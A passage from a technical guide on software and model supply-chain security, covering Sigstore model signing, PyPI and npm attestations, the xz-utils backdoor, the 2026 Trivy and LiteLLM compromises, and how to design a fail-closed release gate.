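The manifest-only version is easy to write by accident, and it correctly detects an altered file in a test. The Linux command `sha256sum -c` also checks only the files on its list. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026), a guide from uv's developer Astral, uses this command to check a single downloaded archive. That is enough for one file, but not for a folder from which a program may load any file it finds.

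### What the signing tool does with extra, missing and ignored files

Sigstore's *model_signing* treats any difference between the two manifests as a loss of integrity, so its tool should reject the folder with `json.py`. The defaults are strict in most respects:

| File | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the manifest | Fails | `--ignore_unsigned_files` |
| In the manifest but missing | Fails | – |
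| Symbolic link (a pointer to another file) | Error | `--allow_symlinks` |
| `.git/`, `.github/`, `.gitignore`, `.gitattributes` | Ignored | A setting includes them |
| Ignored by the signer | Ignored | – |

The option in the first row, new in version 1.1.0, makes the tool check only the files listed in the manifest. It may suit someone who keeps notes in the model folder, but it should be off in a release gate.

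If a publisher tells the tool to ignore a folder, the tool skips everything inside it, including files that an attacker adds later. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher ignored, and the verifier can skip them automatically, so a user may not realise that some files went unchecked.

Even the git files can be harmful. A `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically when the user runs certain commands. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks, but unpacking an archive that includes the `.git` folder does. A gate can avoid this by copying only the files in the manifest to a clean folder and releasing that copy.

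The list of exceptions may grow. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed that the tool ignore files with names such as `*.sig` by default. A company that tests a model could then add its own signed statement to the folder without breaking the publisher's signature. But the tool would also ignore an attacker's program if its name ended in `.sig`. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had a general plan for exclusions.

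The tool has also failed open. In version 1.0, when signature verification failed, the command-line program could report the failure and then report that verification had passed. It exited with the success code, according to Sigstore's release notes, so a gate that relied on the exit code would have approved an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. A team can guard against such bugs by changing one byte in a signed model and checking that its gate blocks it.

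### Who signs models

NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. The company's software for running these models automatically checks the downloaded files against checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves. To do this, they find the right version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification tool. Few people are likely to do this by hand, though a company can automate it.

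The example also downloads the certificate from NVIDIA's server just before the check. Someone who took over that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A gate is safer if it keeps a copy of the certificate and a person must approve any change to it.

IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and to make sure beforehand that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a technology preview. HiddenLayer reports that Kaggle, Google's model hub, is adopting the format.

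NVIDIA also uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that a reviewer has to consider the whole folder because an agent may use any file in it.

### The Update Framework, in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore

OMS builds on earlier work on software updates and build systems, which deals with several different problems.

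**The Update Framework (TUF)** protects people who download updates from a server that an attacker may control. Suppose version 5 of a program fixes a security flaw in version 4. The attacker can't forge a signature, but can carry out a freeze attack by continuing to send the old, correctly signed list that shows version 4 as the latest. A simple updater would then treat version 4 as up to date.

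TUF gives each signed list an expiry date, and clients must reject expired lists. If the most frequently renewed list is valid for a day, an attacker can hide a newer version for at most a day before the client can detect that its information is out of date. By contrast, browsers with soft-fail revocation checks continued the connection when they got no answer.

A model signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from serving an old version of a model in place of a newer one, because the old version's signature is still valid. A gate should therefore also check that it received the version it requested.

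**in-toto** provides a common format for signed statements about software. Each statement identifies one or more files by their hashes and contains a claim about them, such as that a certain build system produced them. An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement. The framework can also describe a whole production process, so a verifier can check whether the right people carried out each step and whether the files changed between steps.

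SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of protection for builds. At level 1, there is a record of how the package was built. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, and level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

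Sigstore handles the identities, the short-lived certificates and the public log. It uses TUF to deliver new verification keys, according to its blog.

### When the signature is missing

A signature can be valid, invalid or absent. If a gate blocks invalid signatures but passes unsigned models, an attacker who can't forge a signature can get an altered model through by deleting `model.sig`.

Blocking everything unsigned works well where one organisation signs everything. Debian, a Linux distribution, builds its packages on its own machines and signs the result, so users can expect a signature every time. A gate for models from NVIDIA's catalogue can use the same rule. PyPI and npm accept packages from anyone with an account, who may have built them on a laptop, and many of these packages have no attestation. A gate that blocked every package without one would stop a lot of ordinary software.

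A compromise is to require an attestation from any project that has provided one before. This blocks a release if an attacker has removed its attestation, without affecting projects that never had one. It doesn't help with the first release of a project that a gate checks, so somebody has to decide whether to accept that project without an attestation.

In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into releases from Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO image-recognition software. The project's own automated workflow built and published these releases, and they had valid attestations. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more malicious releases, which had no attestations. Nesbitt points out that this difference let investigators tell the two groups apart. A gate that required attestations would have blocked the later releases but passed the earlier ones.

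### What PyPI and npm attest

PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023 and introduced attestations in November 2024. PGP is an older system in which each publisher looks after a long-term key. An attestation depends on an identity instead of a key pair, which reduces the risk from lost or stolen keys (PyPI, 2024). Publishers had uploaded more than 20,000 attestations by the time PyPI announced the feature.

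PyPI supports two kinds, which deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes:

- **A PyPI Publish attestation** identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file. A trusted publisher is usually an automated workflow on GitHub or GitLab that the project has registered with PyPI. It gets a short-lived credential for each upload, so there is no permanent token to steal.
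- **A SLSA provenance attestation** links the file to the source code and build system that produced it.

The usual GitHub tool for publishing to PyPI creates only Publish attestations. Nesbitt found that even the wheel for pip 26.2.2 had only a Publish attestation. On npm, a release with provenance has both a SLSA statement and a publish attestation. npm has created them by default since July 2025 for packages that use trusted publishing, if the workflow and source repository qualify.

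PyPI's attestations cover one file each, so they don't provide a signed list of all the files in a release. Someone with stolen publishing rights could add another wheel to an existing release, much as the attacker added `json.py` to the model folder. PyPI introduced its 14-day limit on new files to protect old, stable releases from this. PyPI knew of no such attack, but thought this was only because attackers hadn't realised it was possible.

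Within those 14 days, a user who asks for a specific version may still get a file that wasn't there the day before. Schütze therefore recommends recording the hash of each file as well as the version number. uv does this in its lockfile, a list of everything a project installs, and compares each download with its hash before running anything. It installs only files on the list, so an extra file on PyPI doesn't reach the user. A lockfile doesn't protect against a release that was already malicious when the developer recorded its hashes.

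### The provenance warnings of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, PyPI added a security tab to its project pages. PyPI (2026) now gives each release a provenance state. A release has "full provenance" if every file has at least one attestation of either kind, and "no provenance" if no file has one. The "no provenance" state is common among older releases. It means that nobody can cryptographically verify where the files came from, not that anything is wrong with them.

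There are also four warnings. Pogorelec (2026), in *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, describes what triggers them:

| Warning | What PyPI has noticed |
|---|---|
| Incomplete provenance | Only some files in the release have attestations |
| Inconsistent provenance | Files in one release come from different repositories or build systems |
| Change of provenance | The release comes from a different repository or workflow than an earlier version |
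| Loss of provenance | The project used to provide attestations and has stopped |

These warnings suit the problem because they compare a release with the project's usual practice. The later Ultralytics releases had no attestations, so they would presumably trigger a "loss of provenance" warning today. The earlier ones came from the usual workflow and would probably show full provenance with no warning. Innocent changes can also trigger a warning, such as when an organisation changes its name or moves its code.

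The redesign follows research with users. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that most users care more about what a package can do than about its security, and that an attestation means little to them without an explanation. A prominent warning should help people who look at the page, but developers who run `pip install` won't see it.

pip and uv don't appear to block a release because of these states. PyPI's announcement and Pogorelec's report describe information on web pages, and neither mentions an installer that refuses a release. npm's separate `npm audit signatures` command checks signatures and attestations after installation, but npm can still install a package without provenance. All three programs reject a download that doesn't match the hash they expect, but it is safest to assume that they fail open when provenance is missing or unusual.

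A team that wants to block such releases can have its gate fetch each file's attestations from PyPI, which serves them at a fixed web address, then verify them and compare the publisher with the one on record. The gate should treat a failed request as an unfinished check, not as proof that the file has no attestation. PyPI also lets publishers add attestations after upload, so a release that lacks one may pass later without any change to its files.

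### Signature files that no tool checked

Long before PyPI had attestations, the wheel specification provided for two signature files, RECORD.jws and RECORD.p7s, to go with RECORD, the manifest inside each wheel. In *PEP 815*, Schütze and Woodruff (2025) proposed withdrawing both because no major Python packaging tool created or checked them. The proposal passed in January 2026.

Hardly anyone had used the signature files, RECORD.jws and RECORD.p7s. A search of GitHub found about 635,000 RECORD files, but only eight different RECORD.jws files and no RECORD.p7s files. The signatures couldn't have protected the rest of the wheel anyway, because pip and uv don't check the hashes in RECORD.

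Under the new rule, build tools must not add the signature files, and installers should not verify them. Schütze and Woodruff argue that removing this security feature makes Python packaging safer because it brings the specification closer to what the tools do. A publisher who saw these files in the specification could reasonably have believed that a signed wheel was protected, but an attacker could have altered it and every installer would have accepted it without checking the signature.

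pip and uv do check the hashes that a package index supplies separately from the wheel. The proposal therefore sends users to the index for hashes and attestations. This is less useful for companies whose private index doesn't support attestations, though they can still record hashes in a lockfile.

### What a valid signature does not show

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, presents signing as a way to verify a model's origin and authenticity, but an authentic model can still be harmful. The person behind the Mir2k account could have signed the GGUF files with the trojan attached, and every hash would have matched.

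A valid signature from an unknown account gives the user very little assurance. One from a known developer gives more, because the user can rely on that developer's reputation and care. But the developer can still make a mistake, and someone else may steal their publishing rights.

A gate therefore needs a scanner as well as a signature check. A company can combine the two by scanning a model, signing the approved copy and letting its servers load only models with the company's signature. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool for checking model signatures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The signature check will fail if someone later alters the stored copy, but it will pass every time if the scanner missed malware before the company signed the model.

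### Rebuilding a release from its source

Provenance records which source code a build system used, but it doesn't show that the system didn't alter the code. A second party can test this if the build is reproducible, meaning that they can repeat it byte for byte. If the results don't match, either the two builds differed by accident or someone added something.

The backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows what such a comparison can reveal. In early 2024, a maintainer who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust released two versions with hidden code that could give an attacker access to some Linux servers. The attack had two parts:

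| Part | In the public source repository? | In the release archive? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code, disguised as compressed test files | Yes | Yes |
| Altered build script that extracted and used it | No | Yes |

The maintainer had signed the release archives with valid signatures. Debian built packages for its development versions from one of these archives and signed them, so packages containing the backdoor had a genuine Debian signature. Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

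Someone who rebuilt the release archive from the repository would have got a different build script from the one in the release. Comparing only filenames would have been less useful, because such archives normally contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository. The reviewer would have had to regenerate those scripts with the standard tools and compare their contents. That comparison would still not have flagged the test files, which were in the repository. If the attacker had put the build script there too, the rebuilt archive would have matched.

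PyPI has no standard way to do this. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, by a longtime Python developer, identifies several gaps:

- **The source.** Neither wheels nor source distributions record exactly which source code somebody used to make them.
- **The tools.** A wheel can include a list of the software that built it, but a source distribution has no place for one. Cannon thinks this may require a new format.
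- **The recording.** Build tools could write this list automatically, so that publishers wouldn't have to do anything. Somebody still has to add the feature to the tools.
- **The results.** PyPI has no way to show that an independent party has rebuilt a file successfully.

These gaps affect even packages that contain only Python code. A program still has to assemble the wheel, and an attacker who compromises that program can insert code.

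Cannon suggests that trusted organisations, some of which will be rebuilding packages for their own use anyway, tell PyPI when they reproduce a file. The project page could then name the organisation, and installers could prefer files that have been reproduced. Cannon wants this to be a perk, not a requirement, so a file that nobody has reproduced would still install. That seems right for PyPI as a whole, since a requirement would block almost everything at first. A company could be stricter with the few packages its most sensitive systems depend on, and rebuild those itself before releasing them internally.

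## The LiteLLM compromise: a malicious release sent by a trusted publisher

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials published two versions of it on PyPI that collected passwords and keys from users' machines. The credentials probably came from LiteLLM's pipeline, the automated jobs that test and publish its code. The pipeline had run a security scanner that attackers had altered. LiteLLM then rebuilt the pipeline, but in October an attacker used the new one to publish malware again.

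### How a scan came to steal passwords

The scanner was Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. A job can include ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. The action that runs Trivy is `trivy-action`.

A project usually refers to an action by a tag, such as `0.34.2`. A tag is a label on one commit (a saved state of the code), and anyone with write access can move it to another commit. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers obtained a privileged token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs. The Trivy team replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The GitHub advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) explains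 that the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

On 19 March the attacker altered 76 of the 77 tags in `trivy-action`, using the same method for each:

1. Take the latest code and replace one file, `entrypoint.sh`, the script that starts the scan.
2. Copy the author's name, the dates and the description from the commit that the tag used to point to.
3. Move the tag to the new commit.

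The first half of the new 204-line script searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker. The second half was Trivy's normal scanning code, so projects that used one of these tags still got their usual scan report. Even a fail-closed gate had no error to react to, because the scan had finished and its result could well be correct.

The altered action stayed up for about 12 hours. The attacker also released a malicious version of the scanner itself, Trivy 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours.

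### How Trivy reached LiteLLM

PyPI attributes the LiteLLM compromise to the way the project referred to the Trivy action. The evidence points to a slightly different route. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found no use of the action in LiteLLM's GitHub jobs. The project ran its scan on CircleCI, a similar service, and installed Trivy there with an ordinary Linux command:

```
sudo apt-get install -y trivy
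```

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* identifies the same weakness. The command doesn't specify a version, so it installs the newest Trivy that Aqua's server offers. Like a tag, it is a mutable reference, so the same command can install different code later.

It isn't certain that this command fetched the malicious version. Proulx sampled scan logs from 19 to 24 March, and every scan in the sample had installed the clean version, 0.69.3. But GitHub's advisory lists Linux packages among the ways 0.69.4 reached users, so a scan outside the sample could have installed it during those three hours. A developer could also have downloaded it by hand. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blamed a compromised Trivy package in the scan, but called this their "present understanding".

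They also explained that one bad program could do so much damage because all the steps in the pipeline shared an environment that held permanent passwords for publishing releases. Proulx counted over 230 secrets that the scan job could access, including the PyPI publishing password and keys for cloud services and databases.

A scanner doesn't need a publishing password to look for vulnerabilities, but LiteLLM ran Trivy where it could read one. Anyone who could alter Trivy therefore had a way to publish LiteLLM. Each scanner a team adds to a release gate is another outside program that someone may compromise, so adding scanners can make the gate less secure unless the team isolates them from its secrets.

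### Pinning to a commit hash

Aqua advises projects to refer to an action by the full hash of a commit instead of a tag. Here are both forms:

```
# movable tag
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.34.2

# full commit hash, for version 0.35.0
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

With the tag, GitHub runs whatever code the tag points to at that moment, whereas with the hash it runs that exact commit. If it can't find the commit, the job stops, so pinning to the hash fails closed. However, somebody has to change the hash for every update, including security fixes.

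GitHub's "Immutable" badge was not a safe substitute. The altered tags displayed it too, possibly because the attacker had locked them after moving them.

Pinning also has limits, because a hash covers only the code in one repository, and that code may call other code by a movable tag. Until 9 April 2025, `trivy-action` called `setup-trivy`, a separate action that installs the scanner, by such a tag. The attacker had also moved all seven `setup-trivy` tags, so a project that had pinned an older commit of `trivy-action` could still run malware.

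A hash also does not show who wrote the code. To build Trivy 0.69.4, the attacker changed a reference in Trivy's own release job to the hash of a commit made under another developer's name. A reviewer who checked only that the reference was a full hash would have approved the change.

For LiteLLM's Linux command, the equivalent would have been to request version 0.69.3 and check the downloaded file against a recorded hash.

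### Two malicious versions in one morning

The attacker's first version of LiteLLM ran its malicious code only in some circumstances. The next one removed that restriction:

| Version | Where the malicious code was | When it ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 | `proxy_server.py`, an existing file | When a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module |
| 1.82.8 | The same file and a new one, `litellm_init.pth` | Also whenever Python started |

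Python reads `.pth` files in its package folder each time it starts, and they can contain code. After someone installed 1.82.8, the next Python program on that machine ran the malware, even if that program did not use LiteLLM. The malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, which could give the attacker access to other projects.

Accounts differ on how long users could install these versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself, and because the public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page appeared at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended.

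PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. It also estimated how many of LiteLLM's usual downloads this represented, at a normal rate of about 1,700 per minute:

```
usual downloads in 152 minutes  =  152 × 1,700        =  about 258,000
share that got the malware      =  119,000 / 258,000  =  about 46%
```

Nearly half of all installations took the newest version. Automated jobs often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of affected machines was probably much lower than 119,000. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its server, was not affected because its developers had specified the exact version of each package it installs.

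The attacker also tried to suppress the warning. An hour after it appeared, they closed it from Dholakia's GitHub account, which they had taken over. Hijacked accounts filled the page with comments such as "Thanks for the tip!" Such comments made up 293 of the 334 that Proulx collected. The attacker didn't control PyPI's own button for reporting malware, and 13 people used it.

Three days later, the same group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs identifies them as 4.87.1 and 4.87.2. They were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, until reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine.

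### A gate that the attacker could go around

LiteLLM's own release checks made no difference in March because the attacker uploaded the malicious files directly to PyPI. A publisher's checks cover only files that pass through its release pipeline, so anyone with credentials that work outside the pipeline can bypass them.

LiteLLM paused its releases for a week and rebuilt the pipeline. *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* (Dholakia) describes separate environments for security scans, a separate repository for releases, and PyPI's Trusted Publishing in place of the permanent password. Telnyx also switched to Trusted Publishing, according to Akamai (2026).

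These changes would have prevented the March attack, or at least made it much harder. With them in place, an attacker who wanted to publish a LiteLLM release would try to take over the pipeline instead.

### October: the pipeline publishes the malware

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to May, when someone mistakenly put a file containing a master key in a public repository. The team soon removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but never revoked it.

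The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. In October the attacker used it to get into the tool, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole organisation. They then stole tokens from two engineers and turned to the release process:

1. They proposed a change that would make the release job fetch the package from a malicious repository. The repository's approval rules stopped them.
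2. They used the owner's token to switch off those rules, and made the change anyway.
3. They started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers release a version, so that it could publish fixes more often. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

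The approval rules failed closed until an account with enough permissions turned them off. An approval that the organisation's owner can't remove from within GitHub would have been a stronger barrier. Temporary exceptions are also risky if they apply to every release, since the team can't know which releases will come from an attacker.

PyPI froze the version after about 1 hour and 45 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

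### Which checks would have blocked these versions?

A user's own gate could have applied several checks before installing LiteLLM. The results in the table are inferences from how the attacks worked, since nobody has tested these gates on the malicious files:

| Check by the user | March: direct upload | October: through the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the official source code | Block | Probably block |
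| Attestation required from every package | Block, along with earlier versions | Probably pass |
| Attestation required if the project gave one before | Pass | Probably pass |
| Malware scan | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Three-day waiting period | Block | Block |

**Comparison with the source.** The malicious code from March was never in LiteLLM's main source code, and the two versions had no matching tags on GitHub. A gate looking for the source of 1.82.8 would have found nothing to compare the package with. A fail-open gate might have skipped the comparison and passed the package, so this check works only if the gate treats missing source code as a failure.

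Comparing releases with their source code is practical for a project like this. After the attack, LiteLLM checked 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images this way, and all of them matched. In October, the release job took its code from another repository, so a comparison with the official one should have exposed the difference. But the attacker also had full access to the official repository and could have put the malicious code there.

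**Attestations.** Before March, LiteLLM published with a permanent password, so its releases presumably had no attestations. A gate that required attestations from every package would have blocked the malicious versions and all the legitimate ones before them. A milder rule that applies only to projects that have provided attestations before would have allowed both. That rule would block a repeat of the March attack now that LiteLLM uses Trusted Publishing. But in October the genuine release job published the malware, so any attestation would probably have named the expected publisher.

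Outside researchers regularly scan PyPI packages for malware, but the first report about LiteLLM reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The attacker had encoded the malicious code twice to hide it from simple searches. A gate with a list of approved files would still have stopped 1.82.8, because that version added a conspicuous 34 KB `.pth` file. The list would not have caught 1.82.7, which only changed an existing file.

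### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, also called a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI's example uses three days, which the two main installers write as `P3D`:

```
uv     exclude-newer = "P3D"
pip    uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

When PyPI published this advice in April, the pip setting was due in version 26.1. Version 26.0 accepted only a fixed date.

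A three-day wait would have blocked all the malicious versions from March and October. Even one day would have been enough, because the Telnyx versions, which stayed on PyPI longest, were up for less than four hours. The gate treats every new release as unchecked until other people have had time to examine it, so it doesn't need to detect malware or identify how the attacker got in.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to examine the release during the wait. The 13 reports PyPI received about LiteLLM came from concerned users. If nearly everyone waited three days, fewer users would run into a problem early, and detection would depend more on researchers who scan new uploads. Waiting also doesn't help against malware that stays hidden longer than the wait, such as the xz-utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for weeks.

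Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade, and it now releases fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities privately first. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. A user can also set the wait to zero for a single installation, which is safer than turning it off everywhere.

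A lockfile gives existing projects similar protection. PyPI notes that the common command `pip freeze` isn't enough, because it records version numbers without hashes. When a developer updates the lockfile, the waiting period keeps a brand-new release out of it.

### What PyPI and npm changed

Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for releases older than 14 days. Developers had discussed the idea in January 2024, but the discussion stalled because some projects add files to an old release when a new version of Python comes out. The LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks revived the proposal in March 2026.

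PyPI measured the disruption by checking the wheels that the 15,000 most popular packages had published for Python 3.14. Only 56 projects, about 0.4%, had added such a wheel more than 14 days after the release. Developers at a packaging meeting broadly agreed that these projects could publish a new version instead.

The rule would not have stopped the attacks on LiteLLM or Telnyx, because the attackers published new versions. People who had pinned LiteLLM to an older version were safe in March, and the rule helps keep such users safe if they record only the version number and not the hash. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed.

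npm, the JavaScript registry's installer, turns install scripts off by default in version 12. These are programs that a package can have npm run during installation, so malware in one can start before anybody uses the package. The new default blocks that route unless the user allows the script. It doesn't affect Python packages, and it would not stop a JavaScript version of LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose malicious code sat in an ordinary file and ran when a program imported it. Python has no comparable default for `.pth` files. Proulx notes that the only way to avoid them is to start Python with a special option, `-S`, which few people use.

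## How to build a fail-closed release gate

The procedure below lets a publisher examine a release before anyone can install it, whereas a waiting period depends on other people to examine it. A company can run the same procedure on releases it downloads, before copying them to its own servers.

```
1  frozen   = read-only copy of the release
   manifest = name and SHA-256 hash of every file in frozen
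2  to_check = every file in frozen

   for each file in to_check:
       verdict[file] = "incomplete"
3      type = format identified from the file's contents
       if no scanner covers type:
           verdict[file] = "unsupported format"
           go to the next file
4      if type is an archive:
           unpack it within the limits
           add the files inside it to to_check
5      if type has a fixed layout:
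           check that the layout accounts for every byte
6      run every scanner required for type, in isolation
7      verdict[file] = worst result from steps 4 to 6

8  if to_check is empty, or any file is neither "clean" nor overridden:
       block
9  if frozen still matches manifest:
       publish frozen
   else:
       block
```

Every file starts as "incomplete", and only a finished check can change that to "clean". If the gate's code crashes halfway through a file, or a programmer forgets to handle some case, the file stays "incomplete", which blocks the release.

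### Freezing the release and listing its files

In step 1 the gate makes a copy that no build job can change, because a later job could otherwise replace a file between the scan and publication. The hashes, computed with the widely used hash function SHA-256, let the gate confirm at the end that nothing has changed.

In step 2, the gate makes its own list of the files in the folder, including hidden files, configuration, chat templates and scripts, instead of relying on a list that came with the release. If the publisher keeps a list of approved filenames, the gate compares its own list with that one. It should also reject symbolic links, which can point to files outside the folder.

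Step 8 blocks an empty list because most programming languages treat "every file is clean" as true when there are no files. In Python, for example, `all([])` returns `True`. Without this rule, if someone mistyped the folder's name, the gate could approve a release after scanning none of it.

### Formats, archives and leftover bytes

Step 3 identifies a file's format from its contents because an attacker can choose its name. For example, a ZIP file normally begins with "PK". If the contents fit two formats, the gate should run the scanners for both.

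Checking files by name is still common. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from the private package repository company Cloudsmith, includes a policy that blocks Hugging Face models containing files with any of 16 extensions, such as `.pkl` and `.gguf`. This is a reasonable way to get an organisation's developers to use safetensors, but a pickle named `weights.data` would pass.

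The limits in step 4 cover nesting depth, file count, total unpacked size and time. A publisher can measure its past releases and set each limit at, say, twice the highest value. An archive that exceeds any limit gets the verdict "incomplete". The gate should also compare the two sets of records in a ZIP file, as PyPI does.

Step 5 works for safetensors, GGUF and ZIP files. A plain text file has no layout to compare with, and some Windows installers carry extra data after the program on purpose. For those formats the gate has to rely on its scanners.

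### Scanning, recording and publishing

A malicious file may exploit a bug in the scanner, and the scanner itself may be malicious, as Trivy was in the LiteLLM case. Each scan in step 6 therefore runs in a temporary environment with a disk quota and a time limit. The environment has no publishing password and no network access, so the gate has to fetch new virus signatures before the scan starts.

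In step 7, a program outside that environment reads the scanner's exit code and report, then records the verdict, the reason for it, the file's hash and the scanner's version. If several scanners examined the file, the worst verdict counts, so a clean antivirus result can't override a failed pickle scan. An archive is clean only if everything inside it is clean.

Storing verdicts by hash also saves time. If the next release contains the same 20 GB of weights, the gate can reuse the old verdict, as long as the scanners and their signatures haven't changed.

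Only step 9 should have access to the publishing credentials. Otherwise an attacker can upload files directly, as happened to LiteLLM in March. After publishing, the gate can download the release from the repository and compare it with the manifest again. The publisher can also sign the manifest for users.

### A release with six files

Here is how the procedure works on an invented release of a small AI tool:

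| File | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `README.md` | The scan finishes and finds nothing | Clean |
| `config.json` | The scan finishes and finds nothing | Clean |
| `model.safetensors` | The header accounts for all 6 GB | Clean |
| `client.whl` | The gate unpacks it and scans the nine files inside | Clean |
| `adapter.pt` | The pickle scan reaches its 60-second limit | Incomplete |
| `samples.zip` | The archive is encrypted, so the gate can read only the filenames | Incomplete |

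The gate blocks the whole release. A gate that blocked only files with the verdict "malicious" would have published all six. Publishing only the four clean files would also be risky, because the program in `client.whl` may need the adapter and nobody has tested it without one.

For `adapter.pt`, the gate can retry the scan with a ten-minute limit. If the scan finishes in three minutes and finds nothing, the gate can mark the file clean after only a short delay.

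The gate can't scan `samples.zip` without its password, so more time won't help. The publisher can leave the file out, repack it without a password, or give the gate the password. Leaving it out or repacking it changes the release, so the gate has to start again with a new manifest, though it can reuse the verdicts for the other five files. If none of the three options is possible, a person has to decide whether to override the block.

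### A crashed scanner and an approved merge

A gate can fail open even when the scanner correctly signals that it has failed. GitLab's *Security gap*, a 2026 bug report, describes this happening on GitLab's platform for hosting and testing code, even though the gate's policy was set to `fail: closed`. The gate decides whether a developer may merge a proposed change into a project's main code, so it acts earlier than a release gate, but the logic is the same.

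To reproduce the fault, the reporter ran several scanners and made one of them crash. That scanner looks for known vulnerabilities in the packages that a Java project uses, and the test project asked for a package that doesn't exist. The failure then got lost in four steps:

1. The dependency scanner stopped with exit code 1 and produced no report.
2. GitLab's template for this scanner allows it to fail, so the run as a whole "passed with warnings".
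3. Another scanner, which looks for passwords and keys, finished and produced its report.
4. GitLab announced that the policy violations had been resolved and marked the change "Ready to merge".

When the dependency scanner was the only one, GitLab blocked the change as it should. The fault appeared only if another scanner succeeded. According to the bug report, the likely cause is that GitLab checked for any required report instead of all of them:

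```
required reports:  dependencies, secrets
received reports:  secrets

Is any required report there?    yes, so look for findings: none, approve
Are all required reports there?  no, so block
```

GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* states that every scanner named in a policy must produce a report, so this was a bug, not a design choice. The reporter tried four policy changes, including a separate rule for the dependency scanner, but none helped. The workaround was to stop treating the scanner's failure as acceptable and to turn on a second setting that requires all security policy pipelines to succeed. The Open Group, a standards organisation, made a similar change to its pipelines because a missing scan is hard to notice on a dashboard that combines many projects.

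GitLab has since written a fix. GitLab's *Block MR when required scan job fails without report* describes a check that was at first off by default, behind a feature flag (a switch for code that isn't ready for everyone). The rollout plan, GitLab's *[FF] approval_policies_block_on_failed_scan_job*, targeted version 19.2. The flag is no longer in GitLab's current list, which includes flags from version 19.7. The fix is probably in place, because GitLab removes a flag when it releases the feature, but GitLab would also have removed it if it had withdrawn the fix. An administrator can find out whether the fix is in place by repeating the reporter's test.

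The fix had a gap when GitLab wrote it, because it checks only jobs that are supposed to produce a security report. In GitLab's newer dependency scanner, a separate job first works out which Java packages the project needs, which is the same step the reporter had broken. That job produces no security report, so the fix doesn't detect its failure.

GitLab has also had trouble with scans that neither passed nor failed. GitLab's *Backport of 'Stop unblocking policy approvals when security jobs get canceled'* describes a problem that arose when an option to relax the rules for missing scans was on. A failed scan still required approval, but a cancelled one did not, so anyone able to cancel the scan could avoid the approval. GitLab now treats a cancelled scan as a failed one. Step 8 of the procedure checks only for "clean" because a gate that lists the states it blocks can miss one.

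### A policy that requires "complete" and "safe"

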